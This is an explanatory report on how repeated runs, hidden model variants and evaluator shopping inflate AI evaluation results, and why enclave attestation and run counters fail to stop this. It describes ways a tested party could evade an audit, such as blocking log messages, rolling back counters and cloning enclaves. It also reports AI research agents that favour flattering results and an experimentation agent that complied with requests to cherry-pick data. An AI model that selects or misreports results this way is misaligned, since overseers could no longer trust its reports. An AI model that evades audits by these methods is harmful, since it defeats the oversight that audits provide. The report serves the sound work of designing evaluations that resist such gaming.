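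An attacker can benefit when a checker's mistakes within a run are correlated. Suppose the code contains the banned component in five places. If the checker misses each one independently 2% of the time, it will miss all five in about three runs in a billion. If it judges all five in a single chain of reasoning, one mistake could cause it to miss them all, and the chance of that might be close to 2%. Wu and colleagues found that verdicts on places the model examined in the same batch tended to change together, with a correlation of 0.71, while verdicts in different batches were uncorrelated. Having the checker judge each place separately would therefore make it harder to get a clean pass by luck.

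### Hidden selection among model variants

Dependence also matters when a developer tests several versions of a model in private and publishes the best score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many versions a developer could have tested privately before its published lead over a named competitor stops being evidence that it has the better model. They use 27 as a reference number because Meta reportedly tested that many versions before one release.

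Their model divides each score into true ability, μ, and several kinds of luck. For version v and the competitor q, with luck scaled to a variance of 1, the scores are

- S_v = μ_v + √ρ_b · Z + √(ρ_w − ρ_b) · F + √(1 − ρ_w) · ε_v
- S_q = μ_q + √ρ_b · Z + √(1 − ρ_b) · ε_q

Z is luck that affects every model, such as an easy set of questions. F is luck shared by the developer's own versions, which tend to get the same questions right. Each ε is luck that affects only one model. ρ_w is the correlation between two of the developer's versions, and ρ_b is the correlation between one of those versions and the competitor.

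Choosing the best version gains something only from the ε_v terms, because Z cancels when the competitor's score is subtracted and F is the same for all the versions. This gain shrinks as ρ_w approaches 1, and if the versions are identical, testing 27 of them is no better than testing one.

Yang and Chen judge a lead by assuming that every version is exactly as good as the competitor, the case in which luck is most likely to mislead. For any fixed value of the shared luck, each version has the same chance, q, of producing a lead of a given size. The probability that at least one of the k versions does so is 1 − (1 − q)^k, and averaging this over the possible values of the shared luck gives the overall probability. This is the same calculation as for the uneven checkers, with shared luck in place of differences between companies.

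A single test at the 5% level requires a lead of 1.64 standard errors. With 27 independent tries it requires 2.90. Correlated versions fall in between, and Yang and Chen express each threshold as the number of independent tries that would require the same lead. With ρ_b at 0.5, they obtained these values:

| Correlation between the 27 versions | Lead required, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent tries |
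|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

So 27 hidden versions are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. An outsider knows neither the number of versions nor their correlation, so the method produces a sensitivity curve instead of a single corrected score. For each assumed minimum correlation, the curve gives the largest number of hidden versions at which the lead would still count as evidence. For example, a value of 17 at a correlation of 0.56 means that the lead would still count with up to 17 hidden versions if every pair is correlated at 0.56 or more. The curve doesn't estimate how many versions the developer tested.

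The correlation is hard to guess even with access to similar models. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on 14,042 general-knowledge questions and 1,319 maths problems. Pooling all the questions gave a correlation of about 0.9. But the overall score weighted the tests equally, and 91% of its variance came from the smaller maths test, on which the versions agreed much less. The correlation between overall scores was therefore only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when the researchers treated whole subjects in the general-knowledge test, rather than single questions, as the random sample.

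They then examined 394 claims that one model was better than a neighbouring model from another provider on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In 391 cases the lead was not statistically significant at the 5% level, even before any correction for hidden versions. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Choosing the better of two versions would gain more than that on average at every correlation in the table.

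All three remaining claims lost support under the model with 27 hidden versions and a correlation of 0.56. However, one was outside the range where the model applies, and a cruder correction that assumes nothing about correlation still supported it. The top-ranked model's lead of 2.61 standard errors would support its claim with 27 versions only if the correlation were at least 0.69, or at least 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. On a later edition of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors remained supported under every correction in the main analysis. A claim that loses support may still be true, and the audit does not show that any provider secretly tested versions.

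The calculation of the best of k correlated scores, used above for choosing among different models, also applies to repeated runs of one model, with runs in place of versions. It is simpler in this case because the runs have equal ability. The correlation between runs is the share of the variance that comes from the choice of questions, which was about half for the coding agent above. If a competitor's scores varied in a similar way, 27 hidden runs would be equivalent to at most about 16 independent tries in a claim to be better than that competitor. Against a fixed pass mark on a fixed set of questions, the choice of questions affects every run equally, so all 27 runs count as independent tries.

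The correlations measured between trained versions do not carry over to repeating a test. Neither does the figure of 391, which reflects how few questions separated the models and involved no repeated runs. The simple formula is enough for a pass-or-flag verdict on one codebase, so the bell-curve model isn't needed there. Yang and Chen exclude developers who use each score to design the next version, so their method would not cover a company that edits its code after every flag.

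## How does repeating a test compare with shopping for an evaluator?

A company whose code contains the banned component doesn't have to re-run the checker to get a pass. It could test several versions of its product and submit the one that does best. It could also engage in evaluator shopping, by hiring an evaluator known to be lenient or by commissioning several reports and publishing only the best. These choices differ in what they cost, what trace they leave and whether averaging would undo them:

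| The company chooses | What differs between the options | Cost | Trace | Would averaging help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run | Only chance, because the checker and the code stay the same | One more run, from cents to hundreds of dollars | Logs on the machine that ran the test, which may belong to the company | Yes, if the average includes every run |
| The model version | Real quality as well as chance | Building and testing each version | Saved versions and test records, mostly inside the company | It removes the luck but leaves the real differences |
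| The evaluator | Standards, methods and skill | A new fee, more time, and access for another outsider | Contracts, payments and people who worked on the job | No, if every run uses the same lenient evaluator |
| The published report | Nothing new, because the tests are over | Almost nothing once the company has paid for the reports | Unpublished reports, which the evaluators may also hold | Only if the average includes the unpublished reports |

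### Luck and leniency

A score is the sum of the model's true score, the evaluator's bias and the random error of that run. Averaging n runs divides the standard deviation of the random error by √n but leaves the bias unchanged.

Suppose a model needs 70 points to pass a safety test, its true score is 66, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2. One evaluator is fair and another scores every model 6 points too high. The developer's chance of a pass is then:

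| | One run | Best of 50 runs | Average of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair evaluator | 2.3% | 68% | Almost zero |
| Lenient evaluator | 84% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A single run with the lenient evaluator gives this developer a better chance of passing than 50 secret runs with the fair one. Requiring scores to be averaged over 25 runs defeats the re-run attack, but it makes a pass from the lenient evaluator nearly certain rather than just likely.

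*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) describes the same problem in a scheme for checking AI workflows. One party records a workflow's output, and a challenger reruns the workflow several times and measures how far the recorded text is from the new outputs. More runs measure this distance more precisely but don't change it, so a false record within the accepted distance passes with greater confidence. One false record reversed the order of two American Civil War battles but still scored as very close to a correct answer, because the measure compares the texts' subject matter, not their accuracy. Simulated cheaters in the study also ran the workflow privately and submitted whichever of several candidate texts was closest to the outputs.

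Averaging over several evaluators would reduce the effect of one lenient evaluator, but not if the company picks the whole panel. This is one argument for assigning evaluators at random.

Evaluator shopping becomes much cheaper when the evaluator is an AI system, because new instructions can replace a new contract. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents different personas and had them answer the same question from the same data. The agents often reached opposing conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human research teams had analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between teams with different ideologies. Many of the analyses were defensible, so an outsider who read only one of these would have had little reason to reject it.

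### Re-running software builds

Programmers routinely re-run tests, and the result often changes. When a programmer submits a change to a project, an automated service usually builds the program and tests it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports that developers re-ran 3.2% of such builds and that 67.73% of the re-run builds changed outcome.

Both figures come from Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, who studied 1,960 open-source Java projects. The abstract of their study presents the second figure as a share of the first, as Jarmak does, but the full results use different bases:

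| | Builds | Share of all builds |
|---|---|---|
| All builds | 4,879,460 | 100% |
| Builds with more than one attempt | 155,488 | 3.2% |
| The same, without those that had been waiting for approval | 52,610 | 1.1% |
| Builds that changed outcome | 35,634 | 0.7% |

Ge and Zhang left out 102,878 builds that had only been waiting for a maintainer's approval, for example because they came from a first-time contributor. The 67.73% is a share of the remaining 52,610. Multiplying the two headline figures gives 2.2% as the share of all builds that changed outcome on a re-run, which is three times too high.

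Developers mostly re-run builds whose results they already doubt, so the 67.73% doesn't mean that two-thirds of failures are random. *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (2020), an earlier study of another service, found that 46.77% of restarted builds went from failing to passing. In Ge and Zhang's data, about 29% of the builds whose outcome changed needed more than one re-run, and a few needed as many as 20.

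These figures show that re-running is common and useful, but they are not evidence of cheating. Many of the failures came from unreliable tests or network faults, so trying again was sensible. GitHub numbers every attempt, so a reviewer can see, for example, that a pass came on the fifth try. By default, however, it keeps a project's build history for only three months. Jarmak warns that a system that retries until it gets a pass, without recording the attempts, will accept a growing share of work that passed by luck.

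### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection in AI testing involves choosing among model versions on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model. Developers can test unreleased models there under anonymous labels.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected votes and models' answers about their identity between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for image tasks, bringing Meta's total to 43. The abstract of the paper's conference version attributes the 27 variants only to "one provider". The researchers couldn't see the private scores,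 so they don't know how much Meta gained from choosing among its variants.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a test of the possible gain, in which researchers submitted two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a re-run attack exploits this noise. Intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard error of about 11, so a developer that published the better of two identical copies would gain about 6 points on average. A single pair of copies is too little data to measure the gain directly.

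The two sides disagree far more about testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice, but their paper reports inconsistent gains: about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve, and that the researchers arbitrarily chose its width (the standard deviation), which determines the size of the gain. The arithmetic supports this objection, because gaining 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, while gaining 50 points from 20 requires only about 27.

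LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of this size. On the leaderboard's scale, 3,000 votes between evenly matched models give a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning about 51.6% of votes against the other model, which is a small margin but can change a ranking.

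Unlike repeated runs of one model, variants can differ in real quality. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that is harder to explain by noise alone. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The strength of this defense depends on how much the variants really differ. If their true abilities vary as much as the errors in their scores, half of the winner's lead over the average variant is luck, but that share falls to a tenth if their abilities vary three times as much as the errors.

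New votes on the chosen model gradually remove the luck from its score and keep the real improvement. If the old votes remain in the calculation, an 11-point error from 3,000 votes is still 6.6 points after 2,000 new ones. Under its leaderboard policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena labels the score of a model that was tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers can still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant early. Once testing of a public model begins, however, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the score.

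The two sides also disagree about whether some developers had privileged access. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only certain developers knew about private testing. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to everyone. It also says it tested nine unreleased models in early 2025 for Cohere, the AI company whose research lab led the study. Both sides therefore had an interest in the outcome.

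A developer can also use a different version of a model for each benchmark. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had done this and that the results "were fudged a little bit". LeCun has also said he had almost nothing to do with the project after the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand. If it is accurate, repeating the tests would not have exposed the problem, because each score could have been right for the version that produced it, even though the scores together gave the false impression that they came from a single model.

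### AI systems that select results

An AI system that conducts research can favour good-looking results even if nobody tells it to. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which design experiments, run them and write a paper. Machine learning researchers are supposed to choose among methods using training and validation data, and keep a separate test set for one final measurement. In both systems, the internal scoring step that picks the most promising experiment had access to the test scores.

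The researchers gave the scoring step five experiments from each of 20 projects. At first, the experiment with the best training and validation results also had the best test score, and so on down to the worst. The researchers then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. They repeated each choice ten times, for 200 choices per system under each condition:

| System | Chose the best-trained experiment: normal scores | Reversed scores | Chose the worst-trained experiment: normal scores | Reversed scores |
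|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

The systems use the test scores, since reversing the scores would otherwise have made little difference. The scores in the systems' papers will therefore tend to be too high, for the same reason that the best score from several runs tends to be too high.

Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems deliberately reported only the more flattering of two measures. Some of the systems' odd choices had simpler explanations, such as list order. When asked to choose from 20 benchmarks, Agent Laboratory usually took the first four listed.

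The finished papers gave little sign of the selection. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for it in a set of projects, half of which contained it. The model was right 53.5% of the time when it saw only the paper, barely better than guessing, and 70% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

More recent agents can be very effective at selecting a striking result when asked for one. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data with no true effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result 54% to 98% of the time, about as often as someone who runs 15 to 76 independent tests at the 5% level and reports the best one.

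The researchers also used repetition to detect selection. They reset an agent, reran it on random parts of the data, and checked whether it chose its original analysis more often when that analysis looked favourable than it did overall. In one case, with data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its own search. In another, with data on the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis consistently.

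In simulations, correcting for this ratio brought false positives down to about 5%. But the correction assumes that the person's instructions don't depend on the data, so it can't account for someone who keeps rewriting the instructions until the agent returns an answer they like.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps staff analyse online experiments. Some staff asked it whether any seven-day period showed a significant result, or asked it for a valid reason to exclude an inconvenient date. The agent sometimes complied, and the team now audits completed sessions for such requests.

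Agents don't always select in this way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), 7 of 11 people expected the agent to cherry-pick or otherwise manipulate its results. The researchers read the logs and code from two case studies and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents report selectively. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much of research agents' misreporting comes from selecting results and how much from inventing them.

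### Choosing among credit ratings

Economists have studied a similar problem in bond markets, where issuers usually pay agencies to rate the risk that investors won't be repaid. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models an issuer that can see several ratings and disclose only the best. Each agency is unbiased, so an average of all the ratings would be right. The disclosed ratings are still too high on average, and investors who take them at face value pay too much.

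The arithmetic is the same as for repeated runs, with rating agencies in place of runs, so an issuer's incentive to shop depends on how much the agencies disagree. Agencies give simple assets similar ratings, so the issuer gains little by shopping, but their ratings of complex assets can differ widely. In this model, more competition among agencies makes the problem worse because the issuer has more ratings to choose from.

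*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) adds the possibility that agencies inflate their ratings to win business. In its model, an issuer can refuse to buy a rating it dislikes, so a strict agency may lose its fee. The agency weighs that loss against the damage to its reputation if a highly rated investment fails. Agencies are therefore more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when failures are rare and more investors trust ratings without checking. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* names a similar decline in standards as one of three challenges for AI auditing.

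The evidence on whether issuers shop for ratings is mixed. If they do, securities with only one rating should perform worse than that rating suggests, because some issuers will have hidden a bad second rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that structured securities with a single rating were indeed more likely to be downgraded. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that among the top-rated parts of collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans and other debts), those rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. The agencies also adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

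*Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2012) found no support for the idea that issuers of ordinary corporate bonds shop for ratings. Issuers seemed to seek an additional rating mainly because regulations treat bonds differently above and below a certain grade.

These findings weaken the claim that issuers hid bad ratings, but Griffin and colleagues' findings strengthen the claim that agencies lowered their standards to compete. The distinction matters for AI evaluations because requiring a developer to publish every report would stop it from hiding bad ones, but would do much less if all the evaluators had become lenient to attract clients.

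### Changing financial auditors

A company that expects an unfavourable audit report might replace its auditor in the hope of getting a better report. Early evidence suggested this doesn't work. *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching* (Chow and Rice, 1982) found that US companies were more likely to change auditors after a qualified opinion, in which the auditor expresses a reservation about the accounts. The companies that changed were not more likely to receive a clean opinion the next time.

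Lennox (2000) argued in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* that this comparison can miss successful shopping. Companies that change auditors may be in worse financial condition than those that don't, so many of them would have received another bad report if they had stayed. A study of shopping should instead compare each company's report with the one it would have received if it had made the opposite choice.

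Nobody can observe the report a company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about keeping or changing its auditor, so Lennox used data on UK companies to estimate the probability of an unfavourable report under each choice. The estimates indicate that the companies would have received unfavourable reports more often if they had made the opposite decisions, which suggests that they shopped successfully. Some did so by keeping a lenient auditor, which a study of auditor changes alone would miss.

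Lennox's result depends on how well the statistical model predicts those missing reports. It also doesn't show that the more favourable opinions were wrong. Some companies may have avoided an overly strict auditor, much as an honest company might want a second run after a false alarm.

Changing auditors leaves a clearer trace than re-running a checker in private. A company listed in the United States must disclose the change and report certain recent disagreements with the outgoing auditor. Investors can then ask why the auditor left. However, a company that sounds out several auditors before hiring its first may leave no public record.

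### Selection in formal AI audits

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a re-run attack on a formal AI audit. All the AI cases above involve leaderboards, benchmarks or research results.

This absence is only weak evidence that AI developers don't shop for evaluators. Researchers could look for this kind of shopping in finance because they had public records of ratings, defaults and auditor changes. Few comparable records exist for AI audits. Of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, 17 gave no information about how the evaluators were selected or paid.

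Companies may also be able to avoid an audit. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit and publish the results. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in the first six months. An employer that expects a bad result could avoid producing one by deciding that the law doesn't apply.

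## Why does proof that a run was genuine not show that it was the only run?

In several proposals for confidential AI audits, the checker runs inside a secure enclave, which signs a statement of what it ran. The signature protects the customer from a forged report, but not from a re-run attack, which doesn't involve forgery.

### What an attestation proves

The processor encrypts and isolates an enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside. The owner can still start the enclave, stop it and carry its messages. Attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running there. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give its basic form as

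signature = Sign(hash of the program, nonce)

A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the original changes. For the company's checker, the process would work like this:

1. **Measurement.** When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the program it has loaded. The customer compares this with the hash of the checker that both sides agreed to use.
2. **Nonce.** The customer sends a fresh random number, which the enclave must include in its reply.
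3. **Binding.** After the run, the enclave hashes the model, its instructions, the company's code and the verdict together. If the company has published a commitment to its code, the customer can check that the enclave examined that version without seeing it.
4. **Signature.** The hardware signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip, and the customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.

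The binding step prevents the company from combining a genuine verdict on clean code with a genuine hash of the code it sells. A valid attestation therefore shows that the agreed checker examined this code after the customer sent the nonce and returned a pass.

All of this is still true if the company ran the checker 50 times and only the last run passed. The 49 flagged runs also produced valid attestations, but the company deleted them. Each attestation describes one run and contains no information about any other.

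The nonce limits the attack slightly. The company can't collect passes in advance and pick one when the customer asks, because an old attestation would contain the wrong nonce. But the company can give the same nonce to 50 enclaves and run them at the same time, so a short deadline would only limit how many runs it could do in sequence.

Linking several attestations together doesn't solve this problem either. *Cove*, an open-source framework, combines attested computations into audits with multiple stages and parties. A company could still run the whole audit several times and present only the most favourable result.

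### Publishing results from inside the enclave

*Attestable Audits* makes publication part of the run. The enclave creates an encryption key and publishes an attestation of it. The developer uses the key to send its model, and the auditor uses it to send the test program and questions. The enclave then runs the test, publishes a single overall result and an attestation in a transparency log (a public, append-only record), and shuts down. When a user later sends the model a prompt, another enclave returns the model's answer with the audit result.

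According to the paper's text, the attestation ties the result to the model and the test. In the pseudocode, however, the final signature covers only the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes the result separately. This is probably a mistake, but in a system built exactly to the pseudocode, anyone relaying the enclave's messages could replace the result without invalidating the signature.

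The prototype's scores also varied between machines. The same compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 51.4% of 500 general-knowledge questions correctly in the enclave, and 52.6% and 48.6% on two machines without one. With a pass mark of 50%, it would have passed twice and failed once. The paper attributes the differences to top-p sampling, in which the software draws each token from a small set of the most probable ones. But the paper's settings include a fixed seed, which should make the draws repeatable. Rounding could have contributed, since one machine used eight processor cores and the others four. The paper reports only one score for each set-up, so we can't tell from it how much results would vary between runs in the enclave.

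*Attestable Audits* leaves replay prevention out of its protocols but notes that a real system would need it. A replay presents an old attestation as if it were new. Replay prevention would stop a developer from reusing last month's pass after the rules had changed, for example. It would not stop re-runs, because each re-run produces a new attestation.

If all 50 runs reached the log, anyone could find them by searching for the model's hash. But the user's enclave downloads only "the relevant attestation documents", and the design has no rule for choosing among several results for the same model. A developer could also change one of the model's weights slightly before each run, so that every run would have a different hash and appear to test a different model.

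### Who can keep a result out of the log?

The prototype uses Nitro Enclaves, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, an enclave has no storage or outside network connection of its own. It can communicate only with the "parent" machine that hosts it, and it stops if that machine does. Whoever controls the parent can therefore refuse to forward a result to the log, or shut both down before the enclave sends it.

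*Attestable Audits* assumes that attackers can intercept and alter messages, but it excludes attacks that only block service. This exclusion is common because encryption can't guarantee that a message arrives. A blocked message is just an inconvenience for most uses of an enclave, but in a re-run attack the developer blocks messages to hide failures.

The developer must know the result before the log receives it in order to block only the failures. If the result leaves the enclave unencrypted, whoever controls the parent can read it. The enclave could instead encrypt the result so that only the log's operator could decrypt it. The developer would then have to block results without knowing which were favourable, unless the message's length or the run's duration revealed the verdict. Duddu and He prevent a similar leak by making their model produce the same number of tokens for every answer.

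### How much control the tested party has in Agentic Witnessing

In the system that Rowstron proposes, the customer takes part in the audit by asking the checker true-or-false questions. The company can't obtain a certificate for the customer's questions on its own, but it controls much of the session:

1. The company signs a ticket that contains a nonce, the time and limits on the number of questions and file requests.
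2. It starts the checker in an enclave, and the checker's attestation includes the ticket.
3. It decides whether to admit the customer, and issues a second signed token if it does.
4. The customer questions the checker, which requests files from the company to find the answers.
5. The checker sends each verdict to the company. Once the company has countersigned it, the checker issues a certificate to the customer.

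In Duddu and He's scheme, the nonce proves that an attestation was made for the customer's current request. The nonce in Rowstron's ticket can't prove this, because the company generates it. The second token partly makes up for this by naming the customer's key.

The session's record is a hash chain, in which each value depends on everything before it:

- H₀ = hash(fingerprint of the data, ticket)
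- Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, request i, reply i)

The company and the checker both sign the latest value in the chain as they exchange messages. If the company later claimed that the checker had seen a different file, the values would not match. The chain also preserves evidence of any instructions that the company hid in its code to mislead the checker.

Each session has a new ticket, so it starts a new chain with no link to earlier sessions. The company logs all its messages in what Rowstron calls an evidence locker. But this log is on the company's own hardware, and the company would normally share it only if compelled, for instance by a court.

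Rowstron intends the countersignature to deter manipulation, because a company that has manipulated the checker must sign a record of the manipulation to get its certificate. But a company that dislikes the verdict can refuse to sign, which leaves the customer with no proof of what the verdict was.

The company may not need to wait for the verdict. It supplies every file, so it can see when the checker requests the one with the banned component. It could then send a damaged copy, which wouldn't match the file's fingerprint, and the checker would abort with an error. In the version that Rowstron tested, the company also supplies the access key for the outside language model that does the reasoning, so it could probably interrupt the audit by cancelling the key. Whether the company then gets another session depends on the rules for aborted runs, which are not part of the cryptography.

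Because the checker's software is public, the company can also rehearse by running it privately and asking the questions it expects from the customer. It would learn which answers were borderline and could edit its code before the real session.

### Changed answers in the 21 codebases

Rowstron's test on 21 codebases, described earlier, gives a rough idea of how often a second session might return a different answer. In the second round, with the wrong papers, the system correctly answered "no" to both questions about whether the code matched the paper. The 18 changed answers were spread across the three questions about the code alone:

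| Question | Answers changed | More favourable | Less favourable | Changed to "not applicable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the code complete and tested? | 6 of 21 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Is it production quality or a prototype? | 4 of 21 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Is its cryptography implemented correctly? | 8 of 21 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Rowstron reports that fewer than 20% of the answers changed. That is true only as a share of all 105 answers, including the 42 about the paper. Of the 63 answers that should have stayed the same, 29% changed.

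The cryptography question is the most worrying one when a company needs a "yes". Of the fourteen codebases that received a "no" in the first round, four received a "yes" in the second. If an ordinary repeat had the same effect, many companies would need only a few attempts to get a "yes".

However, the wrong papers may have caused some of the changes, because an AI agent on the questioning side uses the paper to break each main question into smaller ones. For one codebase, Aceso, it asked 35 smaller questions in the first round and 28 in the second. The test also only emulated the enclave, because the computer's processor lacked the necessary hardware. It is therefore evidence about the checker's answers, not about the security of a working system.

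### A checker that forgets its earlier runs

Designers of confidential checkers often want them to be stateless, meaning that they keep nothing from one use to the next. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) describe a "trusted capable model environment", in which a language model acts as a neutral third party. The environment must be stateless, strictly control what information enters and leaves, and use a model that is trustworthy and capable enough for the task. It could reset the model after each computation, or even cut the power to clear its memory.

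Shumailov and colleagues give two reasons for statelessness. A model that remembers nothing can't leak one party's secrets to the next, and it can't discriminate against users because of earlier interactions. The second reason conflicts with preventing re-runs, because a customer would want to treat a company on its fiftieth attempt differently from one on its first, and a stateless checker can't tell them apart.

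One of their examples shows that this can be a problem even without a second run. A regulator and a business agree on a model that checks whether the business stores private data unsafely, and the system notifies both only if the answer is "yes". If the regulator hears nothing, the model may have found no problem, the run may have failed, or the business may have blocked the message. Sending a signed answer after every run would remove this ambiguity.

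Forgetting can also make answers inconsistent within a single audit. Rowstron's checker carries nothing over between questions. It found that the code for StreamBox, a system, did not implement the paper, but it also judged the same code to be complete and tested. A coding tool with access to the whole codebase and all the questions found that the source files were empty skeletons. In the round with the wrong paper, the checker approved StreamBox's cryptography, although the coding tool had found none.

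The checker could count runs without storing private data. It would only need to record who started each run, a hash of the code and a number. But that record has to survive after the enclave shuts down, and a Nitro enclave has no permanent storage. One parent machine can also host four enclaves, which AWS states can't communicate with each other, so four copies of the checker could examine the same code without detecting one another.

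### Restoring an old count

Some enclaves can save data by sealing it, which means encrypting it with a key tied to the processor and the program, then storing it on the computer's ordinary disk. The company could not read or alter a sealed count of its runs, but it could give the enclave an old copy. *The Forking Way* (2024) explains how this attack, called a rollback, works. Applied to a checker that allows only one run, it would go like this:

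1. The checker loads a sealed count of 0, runs, flags the code and seals a new count of 1.
2. The company shuts down the checker and restarts it.
3. When the checker asks for its saved count, the company supplies the old file containing 0. The file is genuine, so the checker allows another run.

A monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only increase, would reveal that the file is out of date. But it can also make an honest company look guilty. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out that a computer may crash after the counter has increased but before the new file is stored. The counter and the number in the file will then differ, just as they would after an attack, and the enclave can't distinguish the two cases.

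A company can get around some counters by cloning the enclave, which means starting several copies at once. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 applications for SGX, an Intel enclave technology, and found that 14 were vulnerable to cloning, including three that used monotonic counters and were safe from rollback. SGX gives every copy of a program on the same machine the same identity and sealing keys, and offers no way to tell the copies apart.

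The study covered databases, password managers and other software, not AI checkers, but one of its examples closely resembles a re-run attack. A password manager may allow only a few guesses, but an attacker who can clone or roll back the enclave may be able to keep guessing. A limit on how many times a checker can run could fail in the same way.

*Proof of Luck* (2017) addresses a similar temptation. In its blockchain, each participant's enclave draws a random number and the luckiest draw wins, so participants would benefit from drawing again. Briongos and colleagues explain that the software prevents cloning by claiming all the machine's hardware counters when it starts. This stops a second copy from running, along with any other program that needs a counter.

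The same researchers had previously built CloneBuster, which detects copies by the way they compete for the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. It needs no special hardware, but it only finds copies on the same machine. A company could keep a different count on each of two machines, because neither can open files sealed on the other.

Briongos and colleagues conclude that full protection requires a trusted third party, and note that SGX enclaves in the cloud can't access hardware counters. For AI audits, this means someone other than the tested party, such as the customer or the operator of a run ledger, should count the runs.

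### Resettable proofs in cryptography

Cryptographers have studied a similar problem in interactive proofs, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true by answering random challenges. In a simple version, the prover sends an opening message, the verifier replies with a challenge, and the prover answers it. If the statement is false, the prover can prepare for some challenges but not all.

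A verifier such as a smart card may not be able to keep a reliable record of what it has done. If the prover can reset the card so that it repeats the same random choices, the prover can learn the challenge, reset the card and choose an opening message that fits it. A company re-running an AI checker usually doesn't know the checker's random choices in advance and just repeats the run until it gets a lucky result.

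*Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) defines a standard of security that covers both situations. The prover may start many sessions, abandon some and choose new statements as it goes. It may reuse one set of the verifier's random choices or switch to another. A protocol is resettably sound if the probability that the verifier accepts a false statement in any of these sessions is negligible. Unlike a checker's miss rate, which applies to a single attempt, this probability covers the whole series.

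To meet this standard, the verifier computes each challenge from a secret key and all the messages in the session so far. It uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. A prover that repeats its messages gets the same challenges, but if it changes its opening message, the next challenge changes unpredictably, so knowing the old one doesn't help. The verifier doesn't need to keep records of earlier sessions, which would suit a checker that has to delete private data.

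The proof compares a prover that can reset the verifier with one that has a single ordinary session. Suppose a prover with ordinary computing power sends at most m messages over all its sessions, and the protocol has c rounds. Ignoring a negligible term for the pseudorandom function,

chance of cheating with resets ≤ mᶜ × chance of cheating in one session

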